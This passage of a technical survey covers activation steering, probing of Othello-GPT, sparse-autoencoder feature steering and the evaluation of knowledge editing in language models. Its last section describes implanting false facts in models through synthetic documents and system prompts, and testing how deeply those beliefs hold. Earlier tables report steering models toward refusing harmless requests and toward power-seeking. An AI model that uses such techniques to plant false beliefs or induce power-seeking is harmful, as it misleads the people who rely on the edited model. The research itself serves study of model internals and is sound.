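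For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, so the component along $v$ is 2. Adding the direction with $\alpha = 3$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, whose component is 5. Projecting it out gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $v$. If the component in run A is −1, the swap gives $(0.2, -1.4)$. Addition moves every state by the same amount, however strongly the concept is already present, while the change made by the other three depends on the current state.

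The third row comes from sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) encodes the state $h$ as feature activations, replaces one activation $z_f$ with $a$, decodes the result, and adds back the part of the state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the change to the chosen feature cancels, leaving $h' = h + (a - z_f)\,d_f$, where $d_f$ is the feature's output vector.

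There are three common sources for the direction. The difference of means needs only labelled examples:

$$v \propto \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h,$$

where $H^+$ holds states from text with the concept and $H^-$ states from text without it. A linear probe gives the direction that best predicts the label. A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions without any labels, but someone then has to work out which one matches the concept.

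A probe's direction and the difference of means can differ even when the data are perfect. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise. A probe can recover the concept exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is proportional to $(1, -1)$. The noise averages out of the difference of means, which is proportional to $(1, 0)$. Adding the probe's direction to the state would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

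### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on who owns the surrounding squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move, and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second model, whose training data left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

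To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at layer 7, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

They then used these probes to edit the internal board. To turn a white disc black, they moved the state $x$ by gradient descent until the probe reported the altered board $B'$:

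$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p$ is the probe and $\mathcal{L}$ its classification loss. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board.

If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the model's top $N$ predictions should be exactly those moves. Each illegal move in the top $N$ counts as two errors, because it also displaces a legal one. Over 1,000 boards that can occur in play, editing reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about one illegal move in every 17 boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence that the model computes legal moves from its internal board, because no training game could have contained those positions.

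A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the representation is linear after all. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than its colour. With this coding, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the same model, while probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

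The first probes failed because a disc's colour is the product of two variables: whether the disc is "mine" (+1) or "yours" (−1), and whether black (+1) or white (−1) moves next. No weighted sum of the two variables can reproduce their product. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

The linear coding also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer:

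| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The board explains only part of the model's behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model was still using the board.

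Others have since repeated the probing results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports up to 99.5% accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" coding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven language models and reports recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy.

### Concepts spread over a long response

An edit to an Othello model can be checked against a short list of correct answers, but a request to write in verse affects every word of the reply, so no single token is enough to tell whether an edit worked. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore choose attention heads by their effect on the probability of whole responses.

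For each question they collect a reply in prose and a reply in verse. They then run the model on the prompt that asks for prose, but replace one head's output $z$ with its output from the prompt that asks for verse. The head's score is

$$\log P(\text{verse reply} \mid \text{prose prompt}, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}) - \log P(\text{prose reply} \mid \text{prose prompt}, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}).$$

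The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so the score adds up small effects throughout the text. The model's preference without the patch is the same for every head, so leaving it out of the formula does not change the ranking. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steer the top-ranked heads together. They also tried estimating the scores with attribution patching, which did equally well on average.

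The method was tested on three tasks: making models refuse harmless requests, making them less flattering about a user's work, and making them switch from prose to verse. Each task used 50 pairs of prompts. A response counted as a success only if another language model gave it full marks for showing the concept, for relevance and for fluency. The table gives success rates for steering with a difference of means, first for heads chosen by patching and then for heads chosen by probes.

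| Task | Qwen1.5 14B | OLMo 2 13B | SOLAR 10.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.24 / 0.14 |
| Less flattery | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.71 |
| Verse | 0.28 / 0.17 | 0.34 / 0.12 | 0.46 / 0.15 |

Each figure is an average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, including many poor ones, so it reflects how well a choice of heads works across settings rather than its best result. At good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task and model except refusal in SOLAR.

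Across the three steering methods, heads selected by patching averaged 0.40, heads selected by probes 0.34 and random heads 0.27. Probe-selected heads sometimes did clearly better. In Qwen, for example, they scored 0.45 and patching-selected heads 0.20 when the researchers replaced each head's output with its average from the verse prompts.

Choosing heads carefully also mattered less than the average results suggest. Steering a random 3% of heads removed flattery every time, and on some tasks steering all the heads worked equally well. The advantage of choosing heads by patching shrank further when the researchers trained the intervention instead of computing it from averages. This fits Wang and Veitch's finding that optimised edits at random heads can match those at selected ones.

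The researchers ran these tests on the same prompts they had used to choose the heads and compute the directions. On other datasets, the best combinations succeeded 40–80% of the time for refusal and 20–80% for verse, but only 10–30% for flattery, which had looked like the easiest task.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders provide ready-made controls for steering, using 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on each of concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

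| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen as the best detector | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, and autoencoder features did worse than a difference of means. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled data raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered steering. The linear probe was also among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

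In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly promote words in the output, and few do both. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly had no effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Amplifying a layer-22 feature for hair by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but amplifying it too much made the model repeat "hair" over and over.

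To find the second kind, they amplify each feature once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check whether the words that its output vector favours become more likely. When they kept only features that scored at least 0.1 on this test, their steering scores were 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, where *AxBench* had reported 0.191 and 0.140. The filter explains only part of this improvement, because the same team scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The filtered scores leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the other methods were scored on all 500.

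In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied to *AxBench* more directly, stating in their subtitle that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. They suspected that many of the features' automatic labels were poor, so they relabelled the features with tags that users had given their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They matched each tag to the features most often active on posts with that tag, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each feature.

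With these labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but usually less well than prompting. This narrows the gap but doesn't clearly reverse the *AxBench* result, because LoRA's score comes from the original 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts they had selected because a feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original 500, which suggests that the new ones were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

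Researchers still disagree about how to select features. *From Input to Output* (2026) selects them using evidence of both what activates them and what they change. On *AxBench* concepts in Gemma 2 2B, its method beat Arad and colleagues' filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, on a measure that also rewards keeping more concepts. This implies that the earlier filter did slightly worse than no filter in this test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering, and suggests adding similar features because an autoencoder may split one concept among several. The choice of layer also matters. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model did not respond even at the highest steering strength, compared with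 46% at layer 36.

### Why the best detector may be a poor control

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) gives a general reason for the mismatch. Suppose two coordinates of a model's state are equal on every ordinary prompt, but the output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Observing more ordinary prompts cannot reveal this, because the coordinates differ only when an intervention changes one without the other.

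Guo and colleagues used the gradient to estimate the effect of an intervention, as in attribution patching, and tested the estimates on four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it was applied only to the last token, while many of the features were active only at earlier ones. In those cases its prediction was zero, which counted as wrong.

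In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first for detecting the behaviour barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this removal changed the state only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

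The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. It predicted the direction of nearly all effects when the researchers steered a feature by its largest observed activation. At five times that strength, most predictions were wrong by more than half their size. Researchers can use gradients to shortlist features, but should then test those features at the strength they plan to use.

### Steering compared with weight edits

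Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both kinds of edit in one formula. If a layer computes $Wh + b$, the edited layer computes

$$(W + m\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m\,\Delta b),$$

where $m$ sets the strength. Adding a fixed direction changes only $b$, so it pushes every input the same way. A weight edit changes $W$, and its effect depends on the input. ROME uses this to change the output mainly for keys that resemble the edited subject's. A fixed vector strong enough to move the Space Needle to Paris would also favour "Paris" in a question about the Statue of Liberty, unless something restricted when it applied. *SAKE* (2025) and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) nevertheless adapt steering to individual facts.

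Steering with a trained vector can change general properties of a response as strongly as changing weights can. Xu and colleagues trained each form of edit with the same objective. The first column shows how much power-seeking the responses contain, rated from 0 to 4, and the other two show overall scores from 0 to 2 on ten *AxBench* concepts.

| Edit | Power-seeking, Gemma 2 9B | Concepts, Gemma 2 9B | Concepts, Qwen2.5 7B |
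|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| MLP weights | 3.50 | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| LoRA | 3.41 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Trained vector | 3.30 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Difference of means, no training | 2.95 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, trained a function that uses the current state to compute the shift. Applied to the residual stream after each layer, it came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04% as many parameters. Steering and fine-tuning differ in what they can express. If a layer adds $F(x)$ to its input $x$, changing the MLP's weights alters $F(x)$ and leaves $x$ unchanged, while steering after the layer acts on the sum $x + F(x)$. Training both together improved on the better of the two by up to 3.8%.

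Damage to fluency depends more on the strength of an edit than on its form. As Xu and colleagues increased $m$, the model's preference for the concept rose steadily and then levelled off. Its ability to write a coherent and relevant answer was best when $m$ was near zero and declined as $m$ moved away from zero in either direction. Edits to weights, LoRA matrices and vectors all followed this pattern. A narrow weight edit can do very little damage. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that MEMIT edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, only from 17.80 to 17.90.

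Steering requires less setup than editing the weights. For a layer with 14,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix has 56 million entries, a rank-8 LoRA update has 144,000 and a steering vector has 4,000. A difference of means needs no training, and *AxBench* computed one from 144 short examples per concept. But the researcher has to intervene on every run, whereas an edited model runs without extra computation. Setting an autoencoder feature also requires its current activation, and if the autoencoder keeps only the $k$ strongest features, finding that activation requires computing every feature's activation.

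Steering is easy to undo because the researcher only has to stop applying it. A weight edit is just as easy to undo for anyone who kept the old weights or the update, but undoing it without either is a research problem. *One Mask to Rule Them All* describes a trained mask that removes selected weights and restores many of the original answers after ROME edits. A mask for only the last edited layer worked about as well on MEMIT's multi-layer edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses the harder case of undoing some edits while keeping the rest.

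## Testing whether an edit changed what it should and nothing else

An edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris should change the model's answers to all questions that depend on the tower's location, and no others. Most editing studies check this with a few prompts per fact. A model can score well on those prompts and still fail to use the new fact elsewhere, or lose unrelated knowledge.

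### Scoring one edit

CounterFact's scores for efficacy, generalisation and specificity count a success when the right one of two answers is more probable. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, use a stricter rule, under which the right answer has to be the most probable of all. If $f^*$ is the edited model, $p$ the edited prompt and $o^*$ the new answer, efficacy is

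$$\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_o P_{f^*}(o \mid p) = o^*\big],$$

which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Generalisation averages the same quantity over rewordings. Specificity averages it over the unrelated prompts, with each prompt's original answer in place of $o^*$.

The two rules can disagree about the same edit. Here are made-up probabilities for the Space Needle edit:

| Prompt | Paris | Seattle | Most probable | Two-answer rule | Strict rule |
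|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in the city of | 0.90 | 0.02 | Paris | pass | pass |
| Visitors will find the Space Needle in | 0.30 | 0.10 | Paris | pass | pass |
| The Space Needle towers over | 0.15 | 0.05 | London | pass | fail |
| Pike Place Market is in the city of | 0.05 | 0.80 | Seattle | pass | pass |
| The Museum of Pop Culture is in the city of | 0.40 | 0.35 | Paris | fail | fail |
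| Lumen Field is in the city of | 0.10 | 0.20 | Denver | pass | fail |

Efficacy is 100% under both the two-answer rule and the strict rule. Switching from the two-answer rule to the strict one lowers generalisation from 100% to 50% and specificity from 67% to 33%. Scores from studies that use different rules are therefore not comparable.

### When the test supplies part of the answer

Many answers are longer than one token, and the usual way to score them is teacher forcing. The test feeds the model the correct answer up to each token and checks whether the model predicts the next one. For an answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a question $x$, the score is

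$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_y P(y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = y_t\big].$$

Suppose each first name and surname is one token, and an edit should teach the model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. If the edited model gets the first name wrong, the test still supplies "Horacio" for the next step. If the model then continues with "Coppola", the edit scores 50%, even though a user would have received a wrong answer. The test also stops after the last token of the correct answer, so it misses whatever the model would have written next.

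In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this protocol with ordinary question answering, in which the model writes its own answer and decides when to stop. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from three existing question collections and edited only the facts a model had got wrong. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. GRACE and WISE store new facts in added memory modules.

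| Editor | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, realistic test | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 88.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| WISE | 80.7 | 21.2 | 91.0 | 12.1 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 1.8 |

Average success on QAEdit across all editors and three models fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. The usual test also obscures how much the editors differ, since GRACE scores higher than ROME on it.

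To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the test on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be lined up so that each row below adds one change to the row above it:

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Put task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
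| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Removing the supplied tokens lowers the score by 8 to 25 points, and removing the length limit lowers it by 17 to 37. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which the usual test would have cut to the correct "April 1st". Reporting the score with and without the length limit is worthwhile because it helps distinguish a model that starts with the right answer and then rambles from one that never learned the fact.

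### Reversed questions

If an edit changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", the model should then answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. Xu and colleagues test this with a benchmark called BAKE. They keep an edit only if the original model answers "London", so that a failure cannot be due to the model not knowing England's capital. When a reversed question has several right answers, such as which books Kafka wrote, they ask a yes-or-no question instead.

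After being edited with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.45% of questions asked in the same direction as the edit, but to only 0.88% of those asked in reverse. When the researchers instead left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, the model correctly inferred the answer to 51.78% of the reversed questions.

This failure is unsurprising given the update formula. The edit targets the key for "Paris", and a question about England produces a different key, so the edit barely affects the answer. Editing is not the only cause, because language models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training also often fail on "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse.

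Reading text in both directions does not fully solve the problem of reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models answer these questions only if training makes them predict the source entity too. Even then, probes and distances between representations suggested that the models store the two directions as separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore builds keys from both sides of a statement and installs both.

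In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a dataset of relations. Some of the models developed a bilinear encoding, in which a relation acts like a matrix between two entities. An edit to one fact carried over to its reverse and to facts that depend on it in these models, but not in models without the encoding. How far an edit spreads may depend on how the model represents the fact as well as on the editing method.

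### Facts that follow from the edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, that person's siblings should now include Prince, and Prince's mother should stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked on the original question and test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 XL. MEND trains a second network to turn gradients into weight updates.

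| Question after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The questions illustrate four types of test, and each score covers many edits. Only questions that used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", were consistently easy, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting.

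The last row is the most worrying, because those answers should not have changed at all. CounterFact's specificity score misses this damage because it is measured on *other* subjects that share the original answer. ROME's change takes effect before the model processes the question, so it can easily disturb other facts about the same subject.

Across four models from 2019 to 2023, average accuracy with weight edits ranged from 38% to 66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt did better, beating ROME by 29 points on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. In most of the 200 ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues examined on that model, the edit did new damage rather than having no effect. The model kept the old answer in only 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, with text like "unknown", and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest.

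### Questions that need several steps

A model might repeat a new fact correctly and still be unable to reason with it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with questions that chain two to four facts, at least one of which has been edited. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. It could already recall that Watt worked at Glasgow, so its answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

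For GPT-J, they report these percentages:

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Question answered | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After ROME edits, the model could recall every fact it needed for 84.6% of the questions but answered only 7.4% correctly, even though a right answer to any one of three phrasings counted.

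Part of the explanation may be that the question doesn't mention the University of Glasgow by name. ROME's edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name, and a model that infers the university internally may do so only after the edited layer. This would also explain why written reasoning helps, since the model then generates the name and processes it as input. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests this more directly by separating questions whose first step uses the edited fact from those whose second step does.

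The 40.5% before editing probably overstates how well the model reasons. Some of those answers may come from memorised shortcuts, such as a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which would remain after an edit to one fact in the chain. A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps, so *PokeMQA* (2023) counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is correct.

The problem persists in newer models. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tests edited models with questions whose answers are sets. Suppose the film *Christine* was shot in Los Angeles, and *Pacific Heights* in Los Angeles and San Francisco. If an edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations of *Christine*, the correct answer to "Where were both films shot?" changes from Los Angeles to Los Angeles and San Francisco. One score measures how many of the new answers the model gives, and another measures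 how many of the old ones it keeps. After a single edit to Qwen2.5-7B, the two scores averaged 24.0% for ROME and 28.6% for MEMIT.

Even these figures may overstate how well the editing methods work. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, MEMIT scored 22.4%, while MeLLo, which keeps edits in an external memory, scored 3.8%. Cheng and colleagues examined individual cases and found that the MEMIT-edited model tended to give the newly inserted answer to any related question, whether or not it fitted, which raises the score whenever that answer happens to be right.

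### What should follow from a false fact?

These benchmarks assume that we know what the edited model should output. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that the correct output is often unclear. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we would have no way to determine the new address. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or context to show what kind of claim it is. The right conclusion also depends on what else the model treats as true.

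The objection applies to some tests more than others. Siblinghood is symmetric, so a new sibling of Prince must have Prince as a sibling. But one BAKE example makes Apple the developer of Windows and expects the model to name Apple when asked who developed Windows. The edit does not rule out Microsoft having had a part in it, so "Microsoft" is a defensible answer. Tests of facts that an edit should leave unchanged, such as who Prince's mother is, mostly avoid the problem. So do edits based on real changes, such as those in *MQuAKE*'s second dataset, which was built from updates to Wikidata between 2021 and 2023.

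Hase and colleagues also trained a transformer from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata facts and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from these, so uncertainty about what an edit should change cannot explain all the failures.

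### Repeated edits

In the results so far, each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits in a row to Llama 3 8B. Under the realistic test, ROME then got 0.1% of the edited questions right and MEMIT none, and both got 0% on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning scored 22.9% on the edited questions but only 0.4% on the unrelated ones. GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged but got only 2.2% of the edited questions right.

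In a test of how well edits last as more are added, MEMIT inserted 100 facts in five batches of 20. Success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added, and the later batches were also less successful. ROME can break down in fewer than 1,000 edits. On *COMPKE*, 100 edits cut ROME's score from 24.0% to 7.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.1% to 1.3% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Together with the results on newer editors, this gives rough limits. A dash marks a limit that the studies did not establish.

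| Editor | General ability mostly intact after | Clear failure by |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | – | 100 to 1,000 edits |
| MEMIT, one fact at a time | – | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| MEMIT, batch-equivalent version | 10,000 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| UltraEdit | 3,000 | – |
| Fine-tuning, one fact at a time | – | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning, repeated passes (LocFT-BF) | 100,000 | – |

The 3,000 and 100,000 figures come from Yang, Tang and colleagues, the 5,000 from Suresh and Hariharan, and the 10,000 from Liu and colleagues. They can't be strictly ranked, because the 100,000 edits went into a 72-billion-parameter model and most of the others into models a tenth of that size. Also, "failure" for AlphaEdit means that edits stopped working, which may not coincide with a loss of general ability. How the facts are supplied seems to matter at least as much as the choice of editor, since MEMIT and fine-tuning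 each appear near both the bottom and the top of the range.

The table also doesn't show how results differ between models. After 3,000 edits, MEMIT's *COMPKE* score had fallen to 2.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 19.1% after one edit to 17.1% after 3,000. Anyone planning thousands of edits should test their model at several points during editing.

### Damage to entities the edit never named

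Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied why changing one fact in a model can harm its knowledge of others. They used a small transformer trained on facts from an artificial graph. The graph has 2,048 entities arranged in three separate rings, each in a different random order. In each ring, eight relations link an entity to the ones up to four steps away in either direction. The training text consists of random walks through the graph, which alternate between entities and relations.

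The two-layer model learned more than a list of facts. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts in its training data, depending on the ring, and did equally well on reversed facts left out of training. When the researchers projected its internal states into a few dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

They then used ROME to change one fact at a time. If the entity one step clockwise from 1 is 2, changing the answer to 3 is an edit of distance 1, changing it to 4 is an edit of distance 2, and so on. To measure the effect on the geometry, they computed the distance between every pair of entities' states before the edit (the matrix $D_\varnothing$) and after it ($D_*$):

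$$R(D_*) = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose three entities all start at distance 1 from one another, and an edit moves one pair to distance 2. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so $R = \sqrt{2}/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.58$. If nothing moves, $R$ is 0.

The table shows how many percentage points of recall the model lost and the distortion relative to an edit of distance 1. In making the edit, ROME used facts from the protected ring to limit side effects and used none from the uninvolved ring.

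| Edit distance | Edited ring | Protected ring | Uninvolved ring | Relative distortion, uninvolved ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 15.6 |

One edit of distance 2 cut the model's recall by two thirds, with similar losses in all three rings. Correcting facts the model had wrong also lowered recall, by about 22 points on average. Across those corrections, the distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). The same link between edit distance and distortion appeared with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, a related editor.

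The size of the damage is probably a poor guide to what would happen in large models. The model tested represented 2,048 entities in a 24-dimensional state, so their directions had to overlap heavily and almost any change would affect other entities. The correlation also does not show that the distortion causes the errors. Nishi and colleagues regard varying the edit distance as an approximate intervention on the geometry but do not claim a formal proof.

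Llama 3 8B shows a similar pattern, and its internal states for the twelve months also form a ring. Researchers used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", moving each answer back by one, two or three months. The larger the shift, the more the ring deformed and the worse the model did on a general reasoning benchmark. Edits to graph neural networks can also worsen results on unrelated nodes.

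### Challenging the new fact

A user may doubt the new fact, or ask for something that depends on it without mentioning it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call an implanted fact's ability to survive such situations "belief depth", meaning how closely it behaves like a fact from ordinary training. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three ways:

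- **Prompting:** a system prompt, the best of 20 that another language model wrote to be as convincing as possible.
- **AlphaEdit:** a series of single-sentence edits that together cover the whole story behind the fact.
- **Synthetic documents:** fine-tuning on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and the like that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used this false fact by asking for code for a smart oven, or for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, without mentioning the temperature. They tested whether it kept the fact under pressure by telling it that its training had included something false and to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

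AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of the story, but the model rarely applied it to related tasks and did not hold to it when challenged. With prompting, the model used the fact in its work and its estimates but often gave it up under pressure. The documents did best on both kinds of test. A second model, Qwen3-32B, mostly kept its implanted facts even when the researchers made it reason for up to 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions.

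The documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data and three of five plausible falsehoods about earlier events.

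The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it links one subject to one object, whereas these facts came with several paragraphs of background. That background helps answer the objection about undefined consequences, because it specifies what else is true in the invented world. The researchers had to break the story into short sentences, and the edits worked badly if a sentence was too long or left out too much context. Adding more rewrites of each claim did not reliably help. The document method also needed far more text, about 20 million tokens per fact.

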